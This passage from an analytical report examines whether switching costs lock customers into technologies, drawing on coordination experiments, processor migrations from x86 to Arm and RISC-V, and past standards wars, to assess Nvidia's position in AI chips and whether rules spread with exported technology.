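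People who drew more than 7 moved first 92 percent of the time in the safer version and 71 percent in the riskier one. Among those with middling draws, about nine in ten moved if their partner had moved, and a similar share stayed if their partner had stayed. Fear of being left alone therefore discouraged people from moving first, but those who did usually brought their partner along. In a further session with 20 people, letting partners state their preferences beforehand helped them coordinate, as Farrell and Saloner had predicted. Heggedal and colleagues also calculated that insuring people against a failed move would make the overall result worse. A government that wants to help a new chip might do better to get large buyers talking to each other than to promise to cover their losses.

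### When one side pays and the other gains

In *Adoption of a new payment method*, Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2023) added a fee that only sellers had to pay. They divided 168 students into markets of seven buyers and seven sellers, who could keep using an old payment method or adopt a new one. The new method saved each side 0.4 per sale, so a seller who made all seven sales with it saved 2.8. But sellers had to pay the fee in each market to accept the new method.

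| Seller's fee | Sellers accepting the new method in the first market | Sellers accepting it in the last market |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 89% | 100% |
| 2.8 | 68% | 68% |
| 3.5 | 75% | 21% |

At the highest fee, universal adoption would have raised a buyer's earnings from 3.5 to 6.3 and cut a seller's from 3.5 to 2.8. Together they would have gained 2.1, but the experiment fixed all prices, so the buyer could not compensate the seller. Over 20 markets, most sellers learned not to adopt.

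A cloud company that supports a second make of chip is in a similar position if its customers get most of the savings. Unlike the sellers in the experiment, it can raise its prices, but competitors may limit how much. The fee was also charged again in every market, so it was more like the cost of maintaining adapted software than the one-off cost of switching. The experiment suggests that maintenance costs can end the use of a technology that people were willing to try.

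Few experiments have included an explicit switching cost. Ballard and Boosey included one in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, which paired people whose platforms might be incompatible. To fix a mismatch, exactly one of them had to switch, and each preferred that the other pay for it. When a failure proved that the platforms were incompatible, people switched less as the cost rose. When a failure could also be bad luck, pairs coordinated more slowly, and some people left platforms that already worked. An engineer whose model gives poor answers on a new chip likewise can't easily tell whether the chip, the software or the model is at fault.

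### What it cost to retrain typists

None of these volunteers had spent years learning to use the first platform. Typists had spent years using QWERTY keyboards, so both sides of the QWERTY dispute cite two government trials that measured how long retraining took.

In 1944 the US Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis recount that the typists needed 52 hours of practice to regain their old speed, and that after about 83 hours they had gone from 32 words a minute to 56. Another 18 typists, who received extra training on QWERTY, improved only from 29 words a minute to 37, although they trained for longer. David cited these experiments as showing that retraining would pay for itself in ten days.

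Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the Navy did not explain how it had chosen the QWERTY group, and that it measured the two groups differently. It used the Dvorak typists' first test as their starting point but averaged several early tests for the QWERTY typists, which hid some of their progress. Dvorak himself was also the Navy's expert on such studies.

Earle Strong ran the second trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. His ten typists trained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the cost of retraining would never be recovered. Dvorak's supporters reply that Strong had opposed the new keyboard before the trial, and that nobody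 else could check his data.

The trials differ more on whether typists became faster after switching than on how much time switching took. Typists lost about 50 hours in one trial and over 100 in the other, but the Navy found a large gain in speed and Strong found none. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the trials had so few typists and an interested party ran at least one of them.

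Strong's comparison is still a good model for testing chips. If a company rewrites its software for a rival's chip and the software runs 30 percent faster, some of that improvement may come from the rewriting, which might have helped on the old chip too. A fair test would give an equally skilled team the same number of weeks to improve the software on the old chip.

### What buyers of real computers did

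*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein 1990; journal version 1993) examines more than 550 purchases of mainframe computers by US federal offices between 1972 and 1983. It estimates how the make of the machines an office already had affected its choice among the five largest suppliers.

Offices tended to buy from the same supplier again. In Greenstein's model, already having a company's system multiplied the odds of choosing that company over any particular rival by more than seven. If an office would otherwise have been equally likely to choose any of the five suppliers, this would raise its present supplier's chance from 20 percent to at least 65 percent. The amount of equipment in the office made little difference. Greenstein suggested that this would be expected if most switching costs come from setting up an operating system and training staff,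 because an office pays for those once, however many machines it has.

An office might have kept buying from the same supplier because it liked that supplier, so repeat purchases don't prove that switching was expensive. Greenstein said his data could not fully separate these explanations, but IBM's product line helped him narrow them down. In the 1960s IBM replaced its 1400 series with the 360 family, which could not run the old software directly. IBM offered an emulator, a program that made the new machine behave like the old one. Government auditors advised redesigning systems instead, because emulation wasted much of the new hardware's power.

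Offices that had an IBM 360 or its successor, the 370, stayed with IBM about as often as other companies' customers stayed with theirs. Offices that had only older IBM machines were no more likely to choose IBM than if they had never owned one. The supplier and its reputation were the same in both cases, so compatibility probably explains much of the difference. Politics may explain some of it, since many people in the field believed that Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw government purchasing, scrutinized purchases from IBM more closely. Greenstein thought that both factors mattered but that incompatibility probably mattered more.

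Government buyers also disagreed about whether to count switching costs when comparing bids. Offices that counted them added the estimated cost of converting their software to each rival's bid, which favoured the existing supplier. In the late 1970s, offices complained that the General Services Administration was ignoring these costs. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) points out a trade-off, because a supplier that can't rely on its customer's switching costs has to bid more competitively. A ministry buying AI chips could also ignore switching costs to get better bids, though it would sometimes pay for a conversion that wasn't worth it.

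Two other studies measured what users will pay to be part of a large network. Neil Gandal (1994) compared the prices of spreadsheet programs and found that buyers paid more for those compatible with Lotus, then the leading program. Hiroshi Ohashi (2003) studied sales of video recorders in the United States and found that buyers valued a format more when more people already owned it. These studies show that network effects influence real purchases, but not that they lock buyers in.

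A similar study of AI chips could compare what cloud companies charge for the same amount of useful work on Nvidia's chips and on a rival's. If customers with CUDA code paid a premium and customers with none did not, this would be good evidence of switching costs. Average prices wouldn't be enough, because they also depend on which chips are scarce. Market shares are even harder to interpret. Dylan Minor, who co-wrote *Competing Matchmakers*, said in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* that real markets offer only "a snapshot in time", which may not show whether a market is tipping or its products are coexisting.

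### Why the laboratory and the office differ

Hossain and Morgan's volunteers could see what both platforms would pay, could switch and return for almost nothing, and had no old software to convert. They also needed only three other people to move with them. Their behaviour shows that a head start and a network effect are not enough to trap people in such favourable conditions. Federal offices, by contrast, had to guess how well a new machine would work and then convert years of programs to run on it.

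The offices with IBM's 1400 series chose much more freely, as the volunteers had. They had old software too, but they faced a difficult conversion even if they stayed with IBM, so staying saved them little. If AI chips work the same way, Nvidia's hold on a customer depends on how well the customer's existing code runs on Nvidia's next chip. A new generation that forces customers to rewrite their most important kernels would let Huawei, Google and Amazon compete for those customers on nearly equal terms.

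Greenstein's estimates apply better to a hospital than to a large AI laboratory, because he left out offices that already had systems from more than one supplier. This removed the customers most like Anthropic, big computing centres such as Los Alamos and Livermore. The closest match to the volunteers in the laboratory experiments may be a government building its first data centre, since it has no code to convert. But unlike the volunteers, it can't see in advance what it will gain from each choice or reverse its decision a few minutes later.

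## The record of x86 and Arm processors

Customers have had chances to leave x86 and Arm for decades, so there is a long record for judging Huang's claim that both are hard to replace. Some attempts to move the market failed and cost billions of dollars. Others, including one Google is still carrying out, were much easier than the engineers expected.

### Why a program is tied to a processor

A processor can run only the instructions in its own instruction set. For example, an instruction to add 1 to a number can be the three bytes 83 C0 01 on an x86 processor and the four bytes 00 04 00 11 on a 64-bit Arm processor. Programmers almost always write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions for one instruction set. Companies that sell software usually give customers the binary but not the source code.

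Anyone with the source code can recompile it for a new processor. The program then runs at full speed, but someone has to fix whatever breaks, and every library the program relies on must exist for the new processor. Without the source code, a user needs an emulator, like the one IBM offered owners of its 1400 series, or a binary translator, which converts the old processor's instructions into instructions for the new one.

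Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Translation at Runtime*, measured how much translation slows x86 programs on Arm chips. QEMU, a widely used emulator, made them 3 to 34 times slower than versions compiled for Arm. Huawei's translator ExaGear slowed long data-compression jobs by only about 10 percent, but some very short programs ran 48 times slower because ExaGear translates a program again each time the program starts. The researchers instead translated programs in advance, using rules that a language model wrote for less than $130. On Huawei's chip, 18 of the 23 test programs took less than 30 percent longer than native versions. Their prototype handles only fairly simple C programs, however, and Huawei has spent more than five years refining ExaGear.

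A translator is what economists call a converter, and its speed determines how fast a rival chip has to be. If translated programs run at 80 percent of native speed, the new chip must be 25 percent faster than the old one for users to lose no speed. At a tenth of native speed, it must be ten times as fast.

### How x86 outlasted its rivals

IBM chose an Intel x86 processor for its Personal Computer in 1981. Microsoft supplied the operating system and kept the right to sell it to others, so companies such as Compaq could soon build machines that ran the same programs. IBM also wanted a second source of processors, so Intel licensed its design to AMD. Software companies wrote for these machines because so many people owned them, and Intel made sure each new processor could run the old programs.

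In the late 1980s and 1990s, several companies sold RISC processors, which had simpler instruction sets than x86 processors and were often faster. They included Sun's SPARC, DEC's Alpha, and PowerPC, which Apple developed with IBM and Motorola. Microsoft released Windows NT for some of them, but few Windows programs were made to run on them. In 1996 DEC introduced a translator that ran x86 programs on Alpha at a respectable speed. It didn't save Alpha, since customers had little reason to buy an expensive fast processor and then lose much of its speed to translation.

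Intel was also catching up. Its Pentium Pro, released in 1995, broke x86 instructions into simpler internal ones, which let it use many of the techniques that made RISC chips fast. Huge PC sales paid for better factories. The RISC companies faced a rival with more software and rapidly improving chips, and it is hard to tell which hurt them more.

Itanium is a better test, because this time Intel was trying to replace x86 itself. Ordinary 32-bit programs can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, which was becoming too little for large servers. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed a new 64-bit instruction set, and the first Itanium chips went on sale in 2001. They could run x86 programs, but slowly. AMD instead extended x86 to 64 bits. Its Opteron, released in 2003, ran old programs at full speed, and customers could convert them to 64 bits later or not at all. Intel adopted AMD's extension in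 2004 but kept selling Itanium, mostly to Hewlett-Packard's customers, until 2021.

Intel had the money and reputation that are supposed to help a sponsor move a market, but it couldn't get most customers to switch to Itanium, an incompatible product. Itanium was also late, and it relied on compilers to work out which instructions could run at the same time. The compilers did this less well than Itanium's designers had hoped, and even programs written for it often ran disappointingly. Itanium probably failed because it combined incompatibility with delay and disappointing performance, since customers will accept a difficult conversion only if they gain something from it.

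### Phones had no old programs

Acorn, a British computer company, built the first Arm processor in 1985. Arm chips suited mobile phones well because they used little power and the company that took over the design licensed it to any chipmaker willing to pay. When the iPhone appeared in 2007 with an Arm processor, nobody had x86 phone programs that they would have to give up. Intel had sold its own Arm chip business to Marvell the year before for $600 million. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said that he had turned down the chance to make the iPhone's chip because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost.

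Intel began putting x86 processors into Android phones in 2012, and this time Intel had the compatibility problem. Most Android apps were written in Java and could run on either processor, but many games contained code compiled for Arm, which Intel had to translate. Intel also subsidised tablet makers that used its chips. Its mobile division lost more than $7 billion in 2013 and 2014 combined, and in 2016 the company cancelled its next phone chips.

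Software was only part of Intel's problem in smartphones. Intel was also slow to match Qualcomm, which sold a processor and a modem together on one chip. Still, Intel failed to win the smartphone market even though it had the world's best chip factories and the largest software base in personal computing.

### Apple moved three times

Apple has changed the Mac's processor three times, from Motorola's 68000 family to PowerPC in 1994, to Intel's x86 in 2006 and to its own Arm chips in 2020. Each time it supplied software that ran the old programs on the new chips. Rosetta, which ran PowerPC programs on Intel Macs, was slow enough that many Photoshop users kept their PowerPC Macs until Adobe released an Intel version in 2007.

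Rosetta 2, Apple's translator for the move to Arm, was much better. It translates most of a program before the program first runs, which avoids the repeated work that slows ExaGear down. Apple's chips also have a mode that follows x86's rules about the order in which changes to memory become visible. In an early single-core Geekbench test, Apple's M1 chip scored 1,687 with native software and 1,313 with translated software, or 78 percent of the native score. The translated score was still higher than any Intel Mac's. Most users could therefore switch immediately without losing speed, and developers had time to recompile their programs. Apple stopped selling Intel Macs in 2023, and *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Apple will begin phasing out Rosetta in 2027.

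In 2012 Microsoft released the Surface RT, a tablet with an Arm processor and no translator. It looked like a Windows computer but couldn't run existing Windows programs. Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold stock the following year. Windows laptops with Arm chips now come with a translator called Prism.

Apple also had an advantage over Microsoft because it was the only company making Macs. Once it announced that it would stop making Intel Macs, every developer knew that future Mac buyers would be using Arm. This removed the doubt about whether others would switch, which kept companies on an old standard in Farrell and Saloner's model. No one can move the whole AI chip market this way, although a government that bans imports of one kind of chip comes close.

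### Arm's share of the cloud

Since 2018, Amazon has rented out cloud servers that run on Graviton, an Arm processor it designs itself. Amazon's *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* (2025) reported that Graviton had supplied more than half of the new processor capacity in its cloud for three years running, and that 98 percent of Amazon's 1,000 largest customers used it. Amazon has since reported more than 120,000 Graviton customers. Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores.

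These figures show that trying an alternative to x86 has become easy and that many large customers now use both kinds of processor. They don't show how many have left x86, because a company that runs one small service on Graviton and everything else on x86 still counts as a Graviton customer.

Arm also says that Arm-based chips account for more than 50 percent of processor computing at the largest cloud companies, according to a June report (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). Some of the growth came from Nvidia, whose Grace Blackwell systems combine its AI chips with an Arm processor. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, gave those systems much of the credit in remarks quoted by the news site The Stack. He added that once a cloud company has Arm in its AI machines, it makes sense to standardise on Arm elsewhere.

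IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) also found that Arm-based systems overtook x86 among servers with AI accelerators early in the year. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that servers without x86 processors made up 44.8 percent of all server revenue that quarter. That figure overstates how widely Arm processors are used, because accelerators account for most of an AI server's price.

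The customers who bought these systems wanted Nvidia's accelerators, and the Arm processor came with them. A supplier with a strong position in one layer of the stack therefore changed what customers used in the adjacent layer. This is some evidence that adopting one product can lead customers to adopt another, but here the seller physically joined the two, whereas a downloaded model does not come with a chip.

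### What Google had to change

Google's move is the best documented. Its engineers wanted their programs to run on both x86 and Arm. Christopher and colleagues analysed 38,156 commits (saved changes to Google's code) made for this purpose, using an AI model to sort them into categories.

| Kind of change | Share of commits | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 84% | 19% |
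| Program code | 1% | under 4% |
| Everything else, including tests, tools and monitoring | 15% | about 77% |

The work began with a few very large systems, such as the databases Spanner and BigQuery. Most fixes were simple, although the teams had expected a huge task. Some programs depended on x86-specific instructions, and some tests failed because Arm rounded a number slightly differently. *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) quotes one engineer who recalled that "the majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff".

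Google's 50 largest users of computing account for only about 60 percent of its use, with the rest spread across more than 100,000 applications. Even meeting with every team about the move to Arm would have been impractical, so Google used a tool that makes the same small change in thousands of places and sends each one for review. The tool produced 84 percent of the commits but only 14 percent of the changed lines. A second system gradually moved applications to Arm machines and moved them back if they crashed or slowed down. In the final phase of one large batch, it moved back fewer than 0.8 percent of applications.

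Google also built an AI agent to repair programs that failed to build or pass their tests on Arm. To test it, engineers undid 245 earlier fixes and asked the agent to fix the same problems. In 2025 it succeeded 30 percent of the time. Ranganathan and Dobson reported that by December 2026 newer models had raised this to 73.5 percent. Over the same period, the number of applications and other software packages that Google had moved to Arm doubled to about 60,000. These account for roughly 75 percent of its server processor use.

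Google is an unusually favourable case because it has the source code for nearly everything it runs, automated tests to catch mistakes, and a central team that can change other teams' code. Uber says it had to untangle years of old dependencies to extend Arm to more than 5,000 services. A hospital that bought its records system as an x86 binary can't recompile it for Arm because it doesn't have the source code.

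However, developers no longer write software only with x86 in mind. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) collected 268 software packages that build on one instruction set and fail on the other. Of these, 163 built only on x86 and 105 only on Arm. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but the split suggests that x86 has lost much of its advantage as the platform where everything works first.

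### Were x86 customers ever stuck?

Customers may have stayed with x86 because leaving was expensive or, as Liebowitz and Margolis would suggest, because Intel and AMD kept making good chips. The timing of the departures favours the second explanation. Apple left PowerPC when PowerPC fell behind Intel, then left Intel after the company had struggled for years to introduce a new manufacturing process. Graviton's growth also came after Intel had lost its lead.

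Intel and AMD processors run the same binaries, so a customer who switches between them needs to convert almost nothing. AMD's share of the market for x86 server processors rose from under 1 percent in 2017 to 35.5 percent by late 2026, according to *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026). *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reported that Intel's share of all x86 processors for PCs and servers had dropped below 70 percent for the first time since 1995.

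Intel lost customers when they could leave easily. But AMD took about nine years to win a third of the server market, even though it often had the better chip and customers could switch with almost no conversion work. Buyers replace servers slowly, and a chipmaker can sell only as many chips as it can get made. If a market can move this slowly without software lock-in, Nvidia's large share several years after rivals appeared isn't strong evidence of lock-in.

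The software base did matter, though, as a comparison of laptops and cloud servers suggests. By the end of 2020 Apple had shown that an Arm laptop could be faster than an Intel one and run longer on a battery. Most buyers of Windows laptops nevertheless stayed with x86, while cloud companies moved to Arm in large numbers. Windows users depend on binaries from thousands of software companies, whereas cloud companies can recompile most of what they run. Windows laptops also had no comparably fast Arm chip until 2024, so software can't explain the whole difference.

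Each explanation is probably right about different customers. Ordinary PC users depended on old binaries, so a rival had to be much better than x86 to win them over, and Intel improved so steadily that for about thirty years no rival was. Once Intel's progress slowed, the customers who had the source code for their software left first.

### RISC-V and China

RISC-V is a newer instruction set, begun at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. Anyone may design a processor for it without paying a licence fee. It has done well in small controllers inside other devices, where the manufacturer writes all the software. Nvidia, for example, uses RISC-V controllers inside its GPUs. It has made much less progress in phones and PCs. This is consistent with old software holding back a new instruction set, but RISC-V chips for larger computers have also been slower than the best Arm and x86 chips,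 so the two possible causes can't yet be separated.

Chinese companies have an extra reason to want RISC-V. Both x86 and Arm belong to foreign companies that must obey export controls. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its most advanced server designs because Arm did not expect to get an export licence. Alibaba has since developed RISC-V processors, including one for servers in 2025. Reuters reported that year that Chinese agencies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V across the country. The organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried that American policy might disrupt their work.

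American control over processor technology thus let Washington influence what Alibaba could buy, but it also gave Alibaba a reason to find technology Washington couldn't withhold. The effect on the wider market will depend on how hard RISC-V is to adopt, and in many ways it is getting easier. Christopher and colleagues note that 98 percent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, already build for RISC-V, which Debian officially adopted only in 2023. They also expect that much of the work Google did for Arm won't need repeating for a third instruction set, which would make the first move away from x86 harder than the next.

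Some of the remaining work is in vector code, which processes several numbers at once and uses instructions specific to each kind of processor. *VecIntrinBench* (2025) tested six AI models on translating such code from Arm to RISC-V. Overall, the models' code outperformed a rule-based tool's code, although some of it ran more slowly than human experts' code.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI chips

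Most AI code resembles Google's software more than a PC owner's. Developers write models in a few frameworks, usually have the source code, and recompile it whenever they change something. The best protection x86 had was thirty years of binaries from companies that have since closed, and AI has no close counterpart to these.

In another respect, AI chips are harder to leave. An Intel customer could switch to AMD, and an Arm customer can choose among several chipmakers, without changing instruction sets. Abraham and Okoli (2026) point out in *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* that GPUs have no shared instruction set. Portable programming tools often reach only 50 to 80 percent of native speed. A customer who leaves Nvidia must also leave CUDA, so they can't change chipmakers first and software later.

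Only 1 percent of Google's commits changed program code, and only 74 of the 38,156 dealt mainly with processor-specific instructions. But Christopher and colleagues found this work especially hard to automate, because code can be correct and still be slow. The equivalent in an AI service is the kernels, which may be a small part of the code but do almost all the arithmetic. A slow kernel can cancel the savings from a cheaper chip.

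Patel told Huang that five large cloud companies provide 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and already write their own kernels to get the last few percent of performance. Huang replied that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and that when something fails, developers want to be confident that the fault is in their own code. Engineers had similar worries about Arm, but Google later found that it had to move fewer than one application in a hundred back to x86.

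If AI chips follow the pattern of server processors, the cloud companies will switch chips first, and many smaller customers will switch with them without doing the work themselves. For example, a hospital that rents its AI through a cloud service may never know that the provider has changed the chip. But a hospital that owns Nvidia machines and employs two people to look after them will probably keep buying Nvidia until its software supplier supports something else.

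## Past standards wars and the rules that came with the winners

Intel's processors dominated personal computing for decades, but Intel had almost no say in how customers used them. A few other standards wars are more useful for judging whether safety norms spread with a product, because in those the winning product came with a rule of conduct.

### Video recorders and the internet

Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed a year later with VHS, an incompatible format. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax had 58 percent of the market from 1975 to 1977 but fell behind in 1978. By 1984 VHS was outselling it four to one.

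Sceptics of lock-in argue that VHS won because it recorded for longer. The first Betamax recorded for one hour, which was too short for a film, while the larger VHS cassette held two hours. RCA, one of the two leading American television brands, then asked for a machine that could record a football game. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, assigned 70 engineers, who extended the recording time to four hours in two months.

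Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to alliances and factories. Sony matched JVC's two-hour recording time within five months, but it refused to license Betamax to Hitachi in 1975 and would not build machines for other brands to sell. JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and several European companies. By 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's production capacity. The two explanations overlap, since longer recording helped the group win RCA, its most valuable American ally. Neither explanation resembles the lucky early lead in Arthur's model. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, found no point at which a lead in the American market became irreversible.

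VHS remained the dominant format until DVDs replaced it in the early 2000s, but no rule of conduct spread with it. The most important rule about video recorders came from the US Supreme Court, which decided in 1984 that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. Film studios had sued Sony, whose Betamax format was losing to VHS, and Sony's victory protected owners of both formats.

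The internet's protocols, TCP/IP, beat a rival with much more official support. Researchers funded by the US military had developed TCP/IP, but in the 1980s most governments expected computer networks to use Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that international committees were writing. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* reports that even the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that supported OSI from August 1990.

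OSI lost because its committees worked slowly and TCP/IP was free and already available. The Pentagon's research agency also helped TCP/IP by paying for versions that ran on popular operating systems, and in 1983 it ordered its contractors to use TCP/IP to stay on its network. That order worked because the contractors had working software to switch to, whereas the later order in favour of OSI required agencies to buy products that were still largely unfinished.

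TCP/IP has been very hard to change since then. Engineers defined a new version of its addressing system, IPv6, in 1996, but 17 years later it carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic.

In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains these standards, considered adding wiretapping features. It declined because laws differ between countries and the extra complexity would make everyone's communications less secure (IETF, 2000). It also noted that it could not require people to use its standards only in moral or legal ways. China has since built its censorship system on the same protocols that Americans use.

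Other governments have copied that system without needing a Chinese version of the internet. AidData's *In backsliding democracies, governments emulate Russian and Chinese digital censorship tactics* examines Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, Serbia, Turkey and Uganda. It finds that widespread censorship is harder to introduce where internet infrastructure is already well developed. Existing technology may therefore make a rule easier or harder to impose, even if the rule isn't built into it.

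### Chinese standards that stayed at home

In 2003 China announced that wireless network equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. The government kept WAPI's cipher secret from everyone except a small group of Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, the US government protested, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. Two years later the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI as a global standard.

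China later required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well, and Apple complied in 2010. This put WAPI into many phones, but hardly anyone outside China uses it. Manufacturers could support both standards, so they could follow China's rule in China without changing anything for customers elsewhere.

TD-SCDMA, China's standard for third-generation mobile networks, had even more help. The government delayed licences for all 3G networks until 2009, partly to give TD-SCDMA time to mature, and then assigned it to China Mobile, the country's largest operator. China Mobile signed up about 200 million customers, but no large foreign operator adopted the standard. TD-SCDMA's successor, TD-LTE, was a variant of the international LTE standard, and chipmakers could support both variants on one chip. Operators in Japan and India adopted TD-LTE.

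For Chinese AI standards to spread abroad, as Jensen Huang fears, they would therefore need more than a large home market and a determined government. TD-SCDMA had both and did not spread. TD-LTE was also compatible with equipment that foreigners already wanted, and Chinese open-weight models may have the same advantage because they run on American chips.

### Rules inside the product

Makers of DVD players had to follow detailed rules. Film studios encrypted their discs, and a player needed a secret key to decrypt them. An industry association gave keys only to manufacturers that signed its licence. The licence required players to block copying and to enforce region codes, which divided the world into six main sales regions. A player bought in Australia would therefore not play a disc bought in the United States, although neither country's law required this.

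The association could sue manufacturers that broke the licence. In 2004 it sued Kaleidescape, which sold a home server for storing copies of DVDs, and eventually won a court order against it. Few companies could ignore the licence, because a DVD player that couldn't play Hollywood films was nearly worthless.

The rules were harder to enforce against people who had never agreed to them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Their work was easier because the maker of one software player had failed to hide its key properly. American courts banned a magazine from distributing DeCSS, but a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen. Region codes were even easier to get around, since many manufacturers sold players that an owner could unlock with a few presses of the remote control.

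GSM, the European mobile phone standard, spread to most of the world. Its designers made one cipher, A5/1, for Europe and a deliberately weaker one, A5/2, for export to countries they did not trust with the first. European governments had decided on this rule, which few users knew about, and it left phone users in those countries with less privacy.

In 2003 the Israeli researchers Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed how to find an A5/2 key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. Because phones used the same key for A5/2 and A5/1, an eavesdropper could pose as a phone mast, tell a phone to use A5/2, find its key and then decrypt conversations protected by A5/1. The weak cipher had put Europeans at risk as well, and a few years later the industry barred new phones from supporting it.

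Lawful interception spread more openly. A 1994 American law required telephone companies to be able to tap calls for the police, and European governments agreed on similar requirements the next year. Telephone standards bodies then wrote technical specifications for tapping. The IETF cited their work when it refused to write its own. Manufacturers had good reason to develop the feature once and include it in equipment for many countries.

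The legal safeguards did not spread with the equipment. Ericsson's switches at Vodafone Greece contained interception software, although Vodafone had not bought the system for managing it. In 2004 intruders secretly activated the software and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. When critics attacked Nokia Siemens Networks for supplying interception equipment to Iran, the company replied that most governments required this feature. This was true, but a phone switch can carry out a wiretap whether or not an independent judge has approved it.

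### The chip that buyers refused

In 1993 the US government proposed building a similar rule into hardware. Its Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls with a strong cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The chip would send an identifying code at the start of a call so that investigators knew which key to request.

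The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the identifying code, so only 65,536 checksums were possible. A modified device could try random codes and, in under an hour, find a fake one that passed. The parties could then use the strong cipher without giving investigators a way to identify the right key.

Clipper had few buyers even before this. The government did not make it compulsory, and people could get encryption software that no agency held a key to. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. The government itself bought most of the phones AT&T made with the chip, and had given up on Clipper by 1996.

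Clipper's technical flaw, which its designers could have fixed, was therefore only part of its problem. Its customers also had alternatives, whereas DVD manufacturers accepted unwelcome rules because they could not get the films any other way. Proposals to make AI chips report their location could meet the same resistance if another company sells a comparable chip without that feature.

### Huawei in phone networks and cities

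American officials often cite Huawei's success in 5G networks as a reason to export AI. AI Frontiers reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has blamed that success on the United States' failure to offer other countries an attractive package.

Huawei contributed heavily to the 5G standard but does not control it, and Ericsson and Nokia build equipment to the same specifications. Even so, replacing Huawei's equipment is expensive, partly because operators added early 5G equipment to existing 4G networks, and the two work together most easily if they come from one supplier. When Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, the government expected costs of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years. American regulators estimated that removing Chinese equipment from mostly small and rural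 networks would cost about $5 billion. Customers were therefore partly locked in, but both governments decided that the security risk was worse than the cost of removal.

While Britain was using Huawei's equipment, it imposed an evaluation regime on the company rather than adopting Chinese rules. Huawei had to pay for a centre in Oxfordshire, opened in 2010, where security-cleared staff examined its products under the supervision of British intelligence. Britain had unusual expertise, however, and a poorer country might not have been able to insist on this.

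Huawei's "safe city" systems are a better test of whether a supplier can spread rules, because they combine cameras with software that recognises faces and number plates. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies 73 agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. Of these, 71 percent were in countries that the campaign group Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". But 71 percent were also in middle-income countries, and income predicted adoption about as well as freedom did. Governments buying Huawei's cloud services had a similar profile, according to separate CSIS data described in Axios' *Huawei's cloud services find government buyers* (2021).

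Nobody has a reliable count of how many places use Chinese surveillance technology. Greitens (2020) points out that outside researchers had found it in anywhere from 18 to 52 countries, while Huawei claimed over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. Huawei's numbers deserve some suspicion. It said crime had fallen by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that had its equipment, but police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

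Spending has continued. A 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on surveillance of public spaces, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Nyabiage reports in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies supplied all 11 and that Chinese banks increasingly finance such projects. Loans make the equipment easier to buy, and CSIS expects high replacement costs to discourage governments from switching suppliers later.

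Researchers disagree about what else countries take on when they buy Chinese digital infrastructure. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, argues that China uses its digital partnerships in the Indo-Pacific to make its authoritarian approach to the internet seem normal. In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz (2021) consider the usual account of China exporting authoritarianism too simple. They emphasise that governments in developing countries want Chinese infrastructure and copy parts of China's approach because they want more control over their own data.

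### Did repression follow the equipment?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They found 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021. China supplied 250 of them and the United States 215. To find the deals, they started with sources that Steven Feldstein had collected for the Carnegie Endowment, then searched company websites and news reports for more.

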